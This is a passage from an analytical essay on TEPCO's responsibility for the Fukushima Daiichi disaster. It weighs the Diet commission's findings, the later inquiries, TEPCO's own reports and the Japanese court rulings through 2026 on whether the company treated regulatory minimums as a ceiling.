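The commission also blamed the law. Parliament and the ministries had amended nuclear legislation piecemeal, usually after an accident, and the legislation's primary purpose was to promote nuclear energy. According to the Japanese report, the legislation as a whole did not make the operator's primary responsibility clear or specify how the government and others should support the operator in an emergency.

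This finding is serious because the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliged Japan to make the operator responsible for safety. It also makes TEPCO's dependence on METI easier to understand, since a company that has not been told plainly that it is responsible can more easily believe that the ministry is. But it is a poor excuse for TEPCO, which ran the plant, knew of the hazard and belonged to a profession that had long accepted that responsibility.

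Several of the commission's seven recommendations try to assign responsibility to the right bodies. The operator should take charge of stopping, cooling and containing the reactors in an accident, without improvised instructions from politicians. National and local government should protect people outside the plant. The operators should monitor one another, and government should publish rules for its contacts with them. A new regulator should be independent of the operators, of politicians and of any body that promotes nuclear power. Its officials should not be able to return to the ministries they came from.

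The commission wanted new rules to apply to old reactors as well. It saw a danger in this, because a regulator may hesitate to improve a rule if doing so would close half the country's plants. It therefore asked for criteria to separate reactors that must close from those where a second-best measure would do. That was a direct response to the fear that had made both sides resist new rules. (The remaining recommendations concerned residents' health, decontamination and the use of independent commissions for unresolved questions.)

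The commission did not trust a new regulator to stay independent on its own, so it asked the Diet to create a permanent committee to supervise it. It also asked for a body with the right to inspect the operators. By law, the cabinet must report to the Diet each year on its response to the commission's recommendations. But the Cabinet Office noted in its summary for fiscal 2020 that some recommendations, including the one for a permanent committee, were addressed to the Diet itself. Legislators therefore had to supervise their own progress in setting up oversight of the government.

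### Was the minimum a ceiling?

Kurokawa came close to using the phrase "treating the minimum as a ceiling" at the commission's fifth meeting, where Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the American nuclear regulator, was the witness. Kurokawa said that operators and manufacturers must not passively assume that a level of safety is enough because the regulator has set it. He added that regulators must not excuse themselves by pointing to the operator's greater expertise or primary responsibility.

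In the Japanese report, the commission wrote that TEPCO's management took no safety measures beyond those the regulations required and did not constantly aim for greater safety, and it asked whether such a company was qualified to handle nuclear power. The English summary has no equivalent sentence. In the corresponding passage, the commission criticises TEPCO for relying on METI and weakening the rules, so foreign readers saw a somewhat different accusation.

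Some of the commission's findings fit the idea that TEPCO met the rules and ignored anything they did not cover. NISA made no rule about tsunamis higher than the JSCE estimate, and the commission found that TEPCO took no protective steps against them, although both NISA and TEPCO knew the danger.

But the sentence in the Japanese report is too sweeping. TEPCO raised pump motors in 2002 without a legal order, and after 1991 it fitted watertight doors against leaks inside the plant. The idea of stopping at a standard also doesn't fit severe accidents, because TEPCO had no official minimum to treat as a ceiling there. Operators set their own measures for such accidents and chose equipment weaker than the regulated kind. TEPCO did less in this area than in those where a minimum existed.

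The evidence better supports the charge that TEPCO helped write the standards it then deferred to. The operators supplied the reasons for ignoring the possibility of a long blackout. They also took part in the work on the tsunami method, and the commission thought their participation improper. They pressed for a milder earthquake guideline and tried to delay rules on severe accidents. The regulators asked about the operators' intentions before introducing a new rule.

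Most of these findings concern the industry as a whole, and influence over a process does not prove an effect on its outcome. The commission's criticism of the tsunami method, for example, does not show that the companies lowered the estimated wave height. The blackout correspondence is stronger evidence because it connects the operators to the reasoning behind a specific gap in the rules, and in 2011 the plant suffered the kind of blackout those rules did not cover.

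The commission also found that TEPCO did not meet the standard in force in 2011. The designers of the first reactors had assumed a maximum ground acceleration of 265 gal, about 27 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. For the back-check, TEPCO adopted 600 gal. Its interim report on Unit 5 covered the reactor building and only seven of the many important pieces of safety equipment, and NISA accepted it in 2009. TEPCO learned from the work that it needed many reinforcements to meet the new guideline, but it had made none at Units 1 to 3 by March 2011. After the accident, TEPCO and NISA confirmed that some pipes and supports at Unit 5 had fallen short of the guideline.

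TEPCO had not filed the tsunami part of the back-check either, and its own specialists had doubted that the existing defences would pass. The missing reinforcements concerned shaking, and nobody has established that shaking caused the meltdowns. TEPCO could also argue that the guideline was not a law and that NISA had tolerated the delay.

"Treating the minimum as a ceiling" therefore best describes TEPCO's conduct between 2002 and 2006, when the JSCE method was the only working standard for tsunamis. After 2006 the phrase understates the problem, because TEPCO kept relying on the old minimum while it put off showing that it met the new one, and its industry worked to prevent further requirements.

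### The dispute over Japanese culture

Kurokawa's preface to the English summary drew more attention abroad than the findings on regulation. He called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced its fundamental causes to habits in Japanese culture, such as reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority and insularity. He wrote that the result might well have been the same if other Japanese people had been in the same positions.

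This cultural explanation spreads the blame over more than a hundred million people, most of whom had no say in the height of a sea defence. If anyone would have done the same, it is hard to hold the people who did it responsible. The explanation also fails to account for why Japanese companies behaved differently from one another. Japan Atomic Power's managers and Takao's group inside TEPCO shared the culture, yet neither was content to wait.

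An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2012) raised a different objection. Shuya Nomura, a law professor and member of the commission, had told the *New York Times* that the report tried to shed light on wider structural problems in Japan. The piece replied that these problems were global and that regulatory capture had occurred throughout the nuclear industry. It is a polemic against nuclear power and offers too little evidence for its global claim. But it is right that the problems were not confined to Japan. The Three Mile Island commission had seen a similar danger in the American industry, where Japanese obedience could not have been the cause.

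Kurokawa gave Japanese readers a more institutional explanation. In the preface to the Japanese report, he pointed to almost 50 years of one-party rule and to the way ministries and big companies recruited new graduates together, promoted them by seniority and employed them for life. For people who rose through them, following precedent and protecting the organisation became important duties. He still wrote of a Japanese mindset, but he tied it to arrangements that people could change. The reference to one-party rule was rather bold, since the party was the LDP, which had pressed for the commission.

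The commission blamed organisational and regulatory systems. Almost all the conditions it described would tempt a company or an official in any country: a regulator inside a ministry that promotes the industry, an operator with better information than its supervisors, and court cases that make it risky to admit that an old decision was wrong. In a later law review article, Kurokawa and Ninomiya also attributed the accident to regulatory capture and blamed collusion between the industry, the ministries and the regulators for a toothless regulatory framework.

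This is a better explanation than national character because it identifies something to reform, but it can also spread blame. The commission wrote that the root causes lay in systems rather than in the competence of any specific individual, and warned that replacing people would solve nothing. Those systems largely explain why NISA did not order stronger defences, but they explain less about why TEPCO's managers chose to wait in 2008.

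## How other inquiries and TEPCO itself explained the failure, 2012 to 2015

Several bodies, including the Diet commission, tried to explain why TEPCO kept defences built for a tsunami of about 6 metres after it had calculated one of 15.7 metres. Three explanations recurred: TEPCO may have thought that meeting the accepted standard was enough, it may have wanted to save money, or its managers may not have believed the earthquake forecast. Which explanation is right matters for prevention, because a company that merely follows its regulator should respond to a stricter rule, while one that is saving money will probably fight it.

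### "We kept the standards"

Yoichi Funabashi, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, organised the first independent inquiry to publish a report. His think tank took no donations from anyone directly involved in the accident, and it avoided working with a university because the power companies funded universities. Lukner and Sakaki write that Kurokawa led this Independent Investigation Commission until he left to chair the Diet's commission, and that its investigators interviewed more than 300 politicians, officials and workers. TEPCO's top executives refused to give interviews or release documents.

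The commission reported in February 2012. It started from how Japan had organised nuclear power, as a national policy carried out by private companies. According to Okuyama, the commission thought this arrangement had damaged how the utilities governed themselves, because it gave them excuses such as "we kept the standards the government told us" and "it's not our fault".

On this view, deference came from policy. A company that carries out the state's programme can easily come to see the level of safety as the state's choice too. The commission also found that NISA and the NSC had far less money and expertise than the utilities, and that neither agency's role was clearly defined. The utilities were therefore defending themselves with a standard that no public body fully supported.

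The explanation is plausible, but the commission had heard little from the executives to whom it attributed this excuse. It also found evidence that suggests a different motive. In 2006, a TEPCO department presented a simulation of a tsunami larger than the company had assumed, and senior officials dismissed it as "academic". They seem to have doubted the science, although an accepted standard would have made it easier for them to take no further action.

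### The myth of safety

Prime Minister Kan set up the government's own committee in May 2011. As health minister in 1996, he had started an inquiry that found his ministry's practices partly to blame for a scandal over HIV-contaminated blood products, and he wanted a similar investigation of the nuclear accident. He chose Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studied how failures happen, as chairman. The committee had no legal power to compel cooperation, and it heard witnesses in private because Hatamura thought they would reveal more that way. It interviewed 772 people for about 1,479 hours, about one and a half times as long as the Diet commission.

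In its recommendations, the Investigation Committee's *Final Report on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2012) described TEPCO as "primarily responsible" for the safety of its plants and criticised it for not preparing adequately for a tsunami above the design height. The committee added that TEPCO did not seem very enthusiastic about finding out what had caused the accident. It was gentler with the government. Lukner and Sakaki point out that the committee found the state's emergency preparations reasonable to some extent and didn't discuss the close ties between regulators and utilities.

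The committee's main explanation was that the utilities and the government "were bound by a myth of nuclear safety" (quoted in Rappler's *Japan, TEPCO ignored nuclear accident risks*). They did not see the danger as real because they thought severe accidents did not happen in Japan. Hatamura (2012), in *Comments at the Press Conference*, showed how a rule could feed this belief. He said that once the NSC had decided operators did not need to consider a long loss of power, nobody thought one was possible.

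But Hatamura also said the myth had been "created to smooth over public unease", which is a different claim. People who believe their own reassurances will not look for a larger tsunami, while those who know better may avoid discussing one because they fear how residents and courts will react. The committee used "myth" for both cases, and Lukner and Sakaki note that it never explained how the myth arose. The private commission went further, tracing it to the government's promotion of nuclear power since the 1950s and to the need to find towns that would accept reactors.

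The committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* also gave the scientific dispute more space than the other inquiries did. It set out the seismologists' disagreement and reported a risk estimate that TEPCO had made using JSCE's research. TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami above the design height at around 1 in 10,000 a year and concluded that this was not a high risk as far as reactor core damage was concerned. That figure was about a tenth of the one its managers saw in 2008, but still a hundred times the designers' one-in-a-million limit. In this case TEPCO accepted the risk on the basis of its own estimate, without rejecting the science or citing a rule.

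Japan's authorities had left open how much risk an operator could accept. The committee wanted government and companies to prepare for disasters that could devastate large areas, regardless of their probability. Kondo, whom it interviewed, had heard similar demands before and thought them unworkable, because someone can always propose a worse case than the one planned for. He argued that a safety goal, an agreed limit on risk, had to determine when an operator could stop preparing. The NSC committee he chaired had proposed such a goal in 2003, and he told investigators he did not understand why the NSC had not given the matter priority afterwards.

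Kondo's complaint helps explain how a minimum could turn into a ceiling. An operator that looked beyond the accepted tsunami height had no official guidance on how much more was enough. This only partly excuses TEPCO, because the company knew the one-in-a-million convention and used it elsewhere in its designs.

### Engineers and international bodies

The Atomic Energy Society of Japan, the professional society for the country's nuclear scientists and engineers, reported in March 2014. Okuyama quotes its conclusion that TEPCO could not complain if people accused it of failing to face the risks revealed by new knowledge and of postponing the safety measures needed to address them. The society also thought TEPCO lacked the ability to manage safety as a whole. This was a severe judgement from a profession that had built and run such plants for decades. The society's conclusion implies that TEPCO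 knew enough to act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a myth had blinded the company.

Two American bodies pointed to weak safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island, suggested in August 2012 that TEPCO might have coped better if its staff had been used to questioning assumptions. In 2014 the US National Research Council called the lack of a strong safety culture an important contributing factor. Both were probably right, but a company can have a weak safety culture because it is obedient, short of money or complacent, so the diagnosis doesn't identify the underlying cause at TEPCO.

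The IAEA's 2015 study came closest to the Japanese government committee's explanation. In its opening report, Director General Yukiya Amano blamed a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. The operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. According to the IAEA, these organisations reinforced one another's confidence, so people tended not to question the level of safety and improvements came late.

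This account explains better than the others how a whole industry could be complacent without anyone planning it. It explains less about TEPCO in 2008, when the company's own tsunami specialists challenged the assumption and their managers knew the result.

### TEPCO's first account

TEPCO ran its own inquiry, in which eight employees under an executive vice-president, Masao Yamazaki, interviewed about 600 people. A panel of seven outside experts was supposed to check the work, but its chairman, Genki Yagawa, attended none of the interviews and compared the panel to a private tutor with no authority.

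TEPCO published its final report in June 2012. The company maintained that its employees had never imagined an earthquake and tsunami like those of March 2011 and "could not possibly have imagined it". In the report's summary, TEPCO added that the earthquake was much larger, with a source covering a far wider area, than either the one in the government forecast or a repeat of the Jogan earthquake.

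That is true of the earthquake, but the plant had to withstand a tsunami regardless of which earthquake caused it, and TEPCO had calculated that one could flood the site. The company described this as a trial calculation for internal discussion, meaning that it had not believed the result.

The summary gives three reasons for the July 2008 decision and attributes them to Muto and Yoshida. They considered the JSCE method conservative enough to keep the plant safe. They thought the forecast's effect on the tsunami height was uncertain because the forecast came without a fault model. They also believed TEPCO should respond to the forecast only once JSCE had considered it and rules were clearly established.

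The first reason is at least partly technical, and the second concerns the science. The third would apply however good the science was, because it makes the company's action depend on somebody else's rule. TEPCO presented this dependence as prudence. It also stressed that the government had acknowledged its 2002 assessment, although NISA had merely given no instructions in reply. Under the principle of prime responsibility, neither point establishes whether the plant was safe.

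The three reasons do not include cost. The private, government and Diet inquiries all rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the tsunami. The public reacted with such hostility to TEPCO's report that the company soon began work on another.

### TEPCO's second account

The new account owed a lot to Takafumi Anegawa, an engineer who had been working on electric vehicles when TEPCO called him back to its nuclear division after the accident. He thought the company could never run a reactor again if it showed no more remorse than it had in the June report, and he began writing a supplement on his own initiative. By then the state owned most of TEPCO's capital. According to a former METI official whom Okuyama interviewed, the corporate affairs and corporate planning departments fiercely opposed giving the work official status. They thought that admitting the disaster was partly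 man-made would mean "selling out" Katsumata and other former managers, who might face lawsuits.

TEPCO nevertheless set up a task force in September 2012 and published the resulting *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* in March 2013. In it, TEPCO acknowledged criticism that its earlier report was self-justification from beginning to end. The company now said that the cause should not be treated merely as a natural disaster, and that it had failed to avoid an accident "which might have been avoided" with ample preparation.

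TEPCO identified four missed chances to strengthen its tsunami defences: the government forecast in 2002, the Sumatra tsunami in 2004, the flooding study in 2006 and its own calculation in 2008. It said that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power at any of these points might have reduced the damage and prevented the large release of radioactive material. TEPCO was no longer arguing that preventing the accident depended entirely on predicting the tsunami.

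### The root-cause analysis

TEPCO picked out conduct that looked wrong in hindsight, listed the factors behind it, and then reduced them to a root cause. It found five problems with the tsunami assumption.

The first was a lack of humility about an uncertain hazard. The tsunami specialists had about 400 years of records and trusted the JSCE method's margin to cover rarer tsunamis. They did not warn other departments against relying on the calculated height alone. The equipment designers overlooked the cliff edge, and the managers focused on whether a huge tsunami would come and gave too little thought to what it would do.

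The second problem TEPCO identified was that people thought it was enough to satisfy "laws, standards and guidelines". TEPCO thereby admitted that it had treated a minimum as a ceiling. Two of the factors behind this show how it could happen without anyone deciding it. The safety and design departments did not realise that JSCE had given no assurance that the trench off Fukushima was harmless, so they took a gap in the method as a finding that it was. The nuclear division had to answer so many instructions from the regulator that staff came to think answering them was enough.

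Third, the company was slow to accept new knowledge. Its managers relied on JSCE and did not fairly consider the government forecast, although many experts had worked on it. They also paid too little attention to the minority of JSCE members who had raised the possibility of a larger tsunami.

The fourth problem was that TEPCO thought mainly of seawalls. Its nuclear departments expected trouble getting money for anything so expensive without thorough studies and a public explanation of why it was needed. Because they were trying to keep the sea out completely, they did not consider cheaper ways to limit the damage if it came in.

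The last problem was that staff believed only perfect protection would satisfy the regulator and the towns around the plant. They assumed that if they admitted the need for any tsunami measure, people would conclude that the plant was unsafe and demand excessive ones. This left them to choose between taking on an enormous project and saying nothing.

TEPCO derived a single root cause from these factors. It said it had judged a tsunami above the design height unlikely despite knowing little about tsunamis, and had therefore lacked the initiative to devise countermeasures and prepare further layers of defence. This root cause leaves out cost and the fear of outside demands, though both appear among the factors, and "lacked the initiative" comes close to restating what TEPCO set out to explain.

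TEPCO was more candid about money in a separate analysis of severe accidents in the same plan. It admitted that its managers had believed further safety measures risked excessive cost, and that much of the budget went on keeping the reactors running more of the time. In the late 1990s, an engineering group at Fukushima Daiichi had drawn up plans against internal flooding and fire but could not carry them through. After a scandal in 2002 over falsified inspection records, TEPCO reorganised the plant's staff, which broke up the group that oversaw reactor safety there.

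TEPCO had several motives for not acting on a risk exposed by a flood at Le Blayais, a French nuclear plant, in December 1999. The plant's designers had allowed for high tides but not for the force of waves on top of them. Water broke through the protective walls, entered three buildings and cut off power. TEPCO looked into the cause and confirmed that Japanese designs allowed for the worst conceivable tides and tsunamis, but it did not pursue the fact that a flood could easily disable every power source. In 2013 it explained that it had been trapped by the NSC's view that a long blackout was very unlikely. It had also worried about the cost, the extra work, and the risk that admitting the danger could lead to a long shutdown or the loss of its permit.

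TEPCO also promised that it would no longer just wait for the regulator to act on earthquakes and tsunamis. It made this promise in its *Table of measures taken arrangement proposed by Committee Ohmae*, a response to an outside review led by the management consultant Kenichi Ohmae.

### What the plan left out

TEPCO did not mention in the plan that its tsunami specialists had pressed for stronger defences in 2008, or that in 2009 they had proposed a body to coordinate the work. Prosecutors learned of both during their investigation in 2012 and 2013. They took a statement from Yamashita, the deputy head of the department, two months before TEPCO published the plan. The public found out only between 2017 and 2019, when the engineers testified and the prosecutors' records reached the courts.

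In the plan, TEPCO criticised the tsunami specialists for not taking an active part in investigations unless management told them to, without mentioning that they had proposed the coordinating body themselves. It also blamed the "former nuclear power management" collectively for turning to JSCE, whereas the self-justifying 2012 report had named Muto and Yoshida. It is unclear whether Anegawa's team knew about the rejected proposals.

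The explanation also affects the remedy. One of the plan's six reforms was to improve the staff's ability to propose additional layers of defence, which is sensible if nobody had any ideas. If specialists had ideas and managers turned them down, the company also needs to decide when managers may overrule specialists and what reasons they must give. Another reform, an internal safety office that reports directly to the board, might have given someone like Takao another way to raise concerns, but TEPCO did not design it with his case in mind.

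Despite the concession in its plan, TEPCO defended its earlier conduct in court. In February 2017 it told the court in the shareholders' suit that its tsunami measures before the accident had been appropriate given the scientific and professional knowledge at each point. In September 2019 it told another court, in a case brought by evacuees, that its actions had been reasonable. These defenses do not flatly contradict the concession, because a company can regret a decision without having been legally negligent. But it is hard to see how the measures could have been appropriate at each point if TEPCO missed four chances to improve them.

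### Could anyone tell the motives apart?

The outside inquiries agreed that TEPCO should have prepared for a tsunami above the design height. They disagreed about how much to blame TEPCO, its regulators or a belief that the company and regulators shared. None measured how much deference, cost and doubt about the forecast each contributed to TEPCO's decision to wait.

This is partly because the outside inquiries lacked the evidence. The private commission could not question TEPCO's leaders, and the government's committee depended on voluntary testimony. TEPCO had the documents and the witnesses, but it was also defending itself against lawsuits.

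Concerns about cost were also hard to separate from doubts about the science. TEPCO's safety designers believed they could not justify very expensive equipment within the company until methods for estimating earthquake and tsunami risk were reliable. Someone who objected to the cost would therefore naturally raise doubts about the science. The managers then referred their doubts to JSCE, which made those doubts a reason to follow the existing standard. A manager in that position might not have known which motive came first.

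TEPCO's construction decisions give some evidence of its motives. In 2009, the year after it put the 15.7-metre result aside, TEPCO reran the JSCE method with newer data on the shape of the sea floor, got a height of 6.1 metres and raised its pumps again. It acted on this increase of about 40 centimetres because the accepted method had produced it, but took none of the inexpensive precautions against the larger wave. A wish to save money cannot fully explain this, but deference or disbelief could.

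With earthquake reinforcement, however, TEPCO accepted that its plants had to withstand stronger shaking and said it was giving the work priority, but according to the Diet commission, the work never started on Units 1 to 3. Neither disbelief nor simple obedience to the standard explains that delay, so cost or workload must have mattered as well. These are only a few cases, but in all of them TEPCO acted promptly only when a measure was both cheap and called for by the accepted method.

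## What the courts decided, 2017 to 2026

The court cases brought out much of the evidence that the inquiries had lacked, but no court had to decide whether TEPCO was a good operator. Evacuees sought compensation from TEPCO and the state, court-appointed lawyers prosecuted three executives, and shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf, each under a different legal test.

| Defendant | What the other side had to show | Result |
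|---|---|---|
| TEPCO, sued by evacuees | That the accident caused their losses | TEPCO pays, without proof of fault |
| The state, sued by evacuees | That the minister unlawfully failed to act, and that acting would have prevented the accident | Not liable (Supreme Court, June 2022) |
| Three executives, charged with negligence causing death and injury | Beyond reasonable doubt, that they could foresee the tsunami well enough to have a duty to shut the plant | Acquitted in 2019; final for two of them in March 2025, after the third had died |
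| Former directors, sued by shareholders | That they breached their duty of care to TEPCO and so caused its losses | Award of 13.3 trillion yen in July 2022, overturned in June 2025 |

### Compensation without fault

Japan's Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes a reactor's operator liable for harm from an accident, even if no one was careless. Article 3 exempts harm caused by an abnormally large natural disaster or social upheaval. *Creating the "shape of this country"*, Kazuto Suzuki's conclusion to the ten-year review that includes Okuyama's chapter, recounts that some people considered applying the exemption to the 2011 earthquake. TEPCO took on the liability. An operator must hold insurance or a deposit of 120 billion yen for each site, and the state can help with costs above that. By June 2022, the state had given TEPCO about 10 trillion yen in financial support.

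Evacuees therefore do not have to prove what TEPCO's managers knew in 2008, and an award to them is not in itself a finding of negligence. In March 2022, for example, the Supreme Court upheld an order for TEPCO to pay 1.4 billion yen to about 3,700 people (Insurance Journal, 2022), an average of roughly 380,000 yen each. In April 2024 the Tokyo High Court increased the sums TEPCO owed another group, basing those awards on Article 3.

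Some judges discussed TEPCO's fault anyway. In slides for a talk in October 2022, Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer in a suit to stop another nuclear plant, listed seven civil rulings between 2017 and 2021 that he said had condemned TEPCO's negligence on the same evidence as the criminal trial. Kaido is an advocate, and the earliest ruling cannot have drawn on all of that evidence, because it came almost two years before the criminal trial ended. But his list shows that the acquittals were not the only judicial opinion on TEPCO's conduct.

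### Would an order from the regulator have prevented the accident?

Claims against the state did require fault, and courts disagreed about them for five years. In March 2017 the Maebashi District Court, in Gunma Prefecture, became the first to find both TEPCO and the state negligent. It held that fairly modest measures, such as a back-up power supply on higher ground, would have prevented the accident. An appeal court later cleared the state in that case, but high courts found it liable in three others. In one of these, the Sendai High Court held in September 2020 that the industry minister could have foreseen a tsunami above the plant's 10-metre ground level by the end of 2002 and should have ordered protection by the end of 2006. The court presumed that an order would have worked, because the state had not shown otherwise.

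On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected this presumption and cleared the state by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the minister had accepted the long-term evaluation and ordered TEPCO to act, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall to stop the tsunami it had calculated in 2008. The calculated tsunami came from the south-east and was at most about 2.6 metres deep near the main buildings, less than half the real depth. A wall built mainly to protect the south-east side would probably have let through much of the real tsunami, which also came from the east.

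The majority found only that the state's use of its powers would not have helped. It did not decide whether the forecast was reliable or whether the minister had been wrong to do nothing. JAIF reported that the government's chief spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, nevertheless said he understood the ruling to mean that the state's failure to use its powers "is not illegal".

The outcome depended heavily on accepted practice. Before 2011, Japanese operators protected their plants by keeping the whole site dry, and the majority saw no sign that experts then thought a seawall insufficient. It therefore assumed that, if ordered to act, TEPCO would have built a wall and nothing else. Justice Hiroyuki Kanno defended this approach in a separate opinion, arguing that a hospital is not negligent for lacking a device that no law or medical standard called for and that other hospitals had not adopted, even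 if the device would have saved a patient. The comparison helps TEPCO less than it seems to, because Japan Atomic Power had fitted flood protection to its buildings by 2009, and the utilities had helped to shape the practice that the court used as its standard. Kanno also found it "hard not to feel" that TEPCO and the state had been excessively slow to examine the forecast.

Justice Koichi Kusano joined the majority for different reasons. He considered what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as forecast. He reasoned that the shaking would have been too weak to cut the plant off from the grid and that most of the water would have entered near Unit 4, so Units 1 to 3 would probably have kept their power or soon regained it. On this view, an order would not have helped in the real earthquake, and the plant would not have needed one in the smaller earthquake. Kusano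 admitted that his argument about the smaller earthquake relied on luck. Unit 4's fuel happened to be in its storage pool, and Unit 3 happened to be drawing power through Unit 2 because of construction work. He was "filled with horror" at this, and added that such reliance on chance could be a strong reason to find that the state had breached its duty.

### The dissent

Justice Mamoru Miura, a former prosecutor, disagreed with the majority about what the law had required of TEPCO. A ministerial order already obliged operators to take "appropriate measures" if a tsunami was likely to damage a reactor. No law or guideline specified that a seawall was enough. Miura thought the minister could have recognised by about July 2003, a year after the forecast, that the plant did not comply with the order.

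If he was right, "treating the minimum as a ceiling" understates TEPCO's failure, because the company stopped at an industry method that was less strict than the law. But the order was so general that TEPCO and NISA could easily mistake the method for the legal requirement.

Miura described an exchange from August 2002 that shows how this happened. NISA asked TEPCO about the new forecast, and TEPCO replied that tsunami earthquakes occurred only in particular places. NISA told TEPCO to find out the basis for the forecast. TEPCO asked one member of the panel that had prepared it, who said he had objected but that the panel had concluded such earthquakes could happen anywhere. TEPCO then told NISA that the JSCE method did not require it to assume a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and that it would deal with the issue through research on probabilities. NISA accepted this, although the JSCE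 method had been published five months before the forecast.

Miura reasoned that because a seawall takes years to build, an order would have required TEPCO to waterproof its emergency power equipment in the meantime. TEPCO would have had more than seven and a half years to do the waterproofing, and should have kept it as a second layer of protection once the seawall was finished. Kanno had stressed that the real earthquake released over 20 times the energy of the forecast one. Miura thought the relevant question was whether water would reach the power supply, and near the main buildings the real flood was only about twice as deep as the calculated one. He concluded that waterproofing with a proper safety margin would probably have prevented the accident.

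Miura's account of TEPCO's duty is more convincing than his account of the outcome, which depends on how strong the doors would have been and whether engineers would have found every opening. He considered TEPCO primarily responsible for safety and the state secondarily responsible, but he would have made both liable for the evacuees' full losses.

### The rulings since 2022

Later courts have followed the majority. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not it could have foreseen a tsunami above the site, because an order would not have prevented the accident. For the same reason, the Osaka District Court ruled on 2 September 2026 that the state was not liable to 221 people from 79 households who had left the disaster area for western Japan and elsewhere. It ordered TEPCO to pay some of them a total of about 90 million yen. The plaintiffs had claimed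 2.9 billion yen from TEPCO and the state. Xinhua (2026) reported that they would appeal, and that one of them, Akiko Morimatsu, complained that courts had kept modelling their decisions on the 2022 ruling.

The Tokyo District Court dismissed another claim against the state on 28 October 2026, but ordered TEPCO to pay just over 63 million yen to 212 of the 233 plaintiffs, or about 300,000 yen each. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported the award and noted that the Sendai High Court had ruled in a further case over the accident on 16 October. Other evacuees have given up waiting for a judgment against the state and settled with TEPCO. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) linked one such settlement, in August, to the Supreme Court's decision.

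These decisions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because lower courts are applying one precedent, and that precedent is little evidence of whether TEPCO or NISA behaved well.

### The criminal trial

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, citing insufficient evidence and little chance of a conviction, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. But a citizens' panel with the power to overrule them twice voted for a trial. In February 2016 court-appointed lawyers indicted former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, Sakae Muto, and Ichiro Takekuro, who had headed the nuclear division in 2008. The charges concerned the deaths of 44 people after the evacuation, many of them hospital patients, and injuries to 13 people in the hydrogen explosions. The executives said they had known about the tsunami studies but had trusted the staff responsible for nuclear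 safety.

The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three executives in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict on 18 January 2023. The Supreme Court summarised the High Court's reasoning in its decision of 5 March 2025. The lawyers acting as prosecutors had argued that the executives should have shut the plant until a seawall or other works were complete, not that TEPCO could have finished the works in time to prevent the accident. The High Court considered a shutdown a drastic step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so it required a correspondingly strong warning of a tsunami above 10 metres.

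The judges did not think the forecast was strong enough. They accepted that TEPCO could not simply ignore it, but it had limited scientific support, the government's earthquake headquarters had rated its reliability as rather low, and other public bodies had not built it into their disaster plans. The judges also rejected the 15.7-metre result because the accepted standard, the JSCE method, placed no earthquake source along the trench off Fukushima. They held that a height calculated by combining that method with the forecast could not show a realistic danger.

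That last step is hard to follow. If the method's omission of Fukushima counted against any calculation that filled the gap, no operator could use the method to discover that the gap was dangerous. Kusano, who also sat on the 2025 case, described the calculation as a correct application of the method to the forecast.

The Supreme Court unanimously found nothing unreasonable in the acquittals. Katsumata had died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. The other two defendants' acquittals became final on 11 March 2025, exactly 14 years after the accident, with nobody held criminally responsible (The Japan Times, 2025). Masahide Maeda (2025), a criminal law scholar, considered the result a normal application of Japanese case law on negligence. In an earlier commentary, Maeda (2023) had called the case borderline because prosecutors had declined to bring charges despite the accident's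 serious consequences.

### The duty to report

Kusano agreed with the acquittals but added an opinion about a charge that nobody had brought. He thought the executives' most urgent duty was to ensure that TEPCO promptly gave the state important safety information. TEPCO had kept the 2008 calculation from NISA for more than two years and ten months.

Under the law at the time, the minister could order an operator to make a plant meet the technical standards. Each reactor had to stop for an inspection at least every 13 months, and in Kusano's reading it could not pass that inspection until the operator had complied with such an order. If TEPCO had reported the calculation and the minister had issued an order, both without delay, all the reactors on the 10-metre ground would have shut down within 13 months. They would still have been idle when the tsunami came, because TEPCO could not have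 finished the works by then. Kusano thought the shutdown might have prevented the deaths and injuries even if the plant had lost all power.

He acknowledged that the minister might not have issued the order. That doubt is serious, given how easily NISA accepted TEPCO's explanation in 2002 and how little it did to speed up the back-check. But his argument avoids the problem that defeated the prosecution. A company may need strong evidence to close a plant, but much less to tell its regulator that it has calculated a wave reaching 5.7 metres above the ground its reactors stand on.

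### The shareholders' suit

The shareholders sued on TEPCO's behalf in March 2012, after the company's auditors declined to do so. On 13 July 2022, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court cleared the state, the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and a former president, Masataka Shimizu, to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, then about 94 billion dollars. The sum consisted of 1.615 trillion yen for decommissioning the plant and treating contaminated water, 7.0834 trillion for compensation to victims and 4.6226 trillion for decontamination and waste storage. The court found that a fifth director had also failed in his duty, but only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

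The court considered the forecast scientifically reliable and held that managers who knew of it had to act. *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022) reports that the court said they had failed in their duty to take the utmost safety precautions. The judges counted watertight doors among the measures the directors should have ordered, although the Supreme Court's majority had just declined to assume that a government order would have led to their installation.

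On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. In its judgment, published by Courts of Japan, the court endorsed the principle of prime responsibility. It said an operator must use the latest scientific knowledge to prevent a severe accident, because such an accident could lead to the collapse of the country. It also found that Japanese law, including the Compensation Act, presupposes the operator's primary responsibility.

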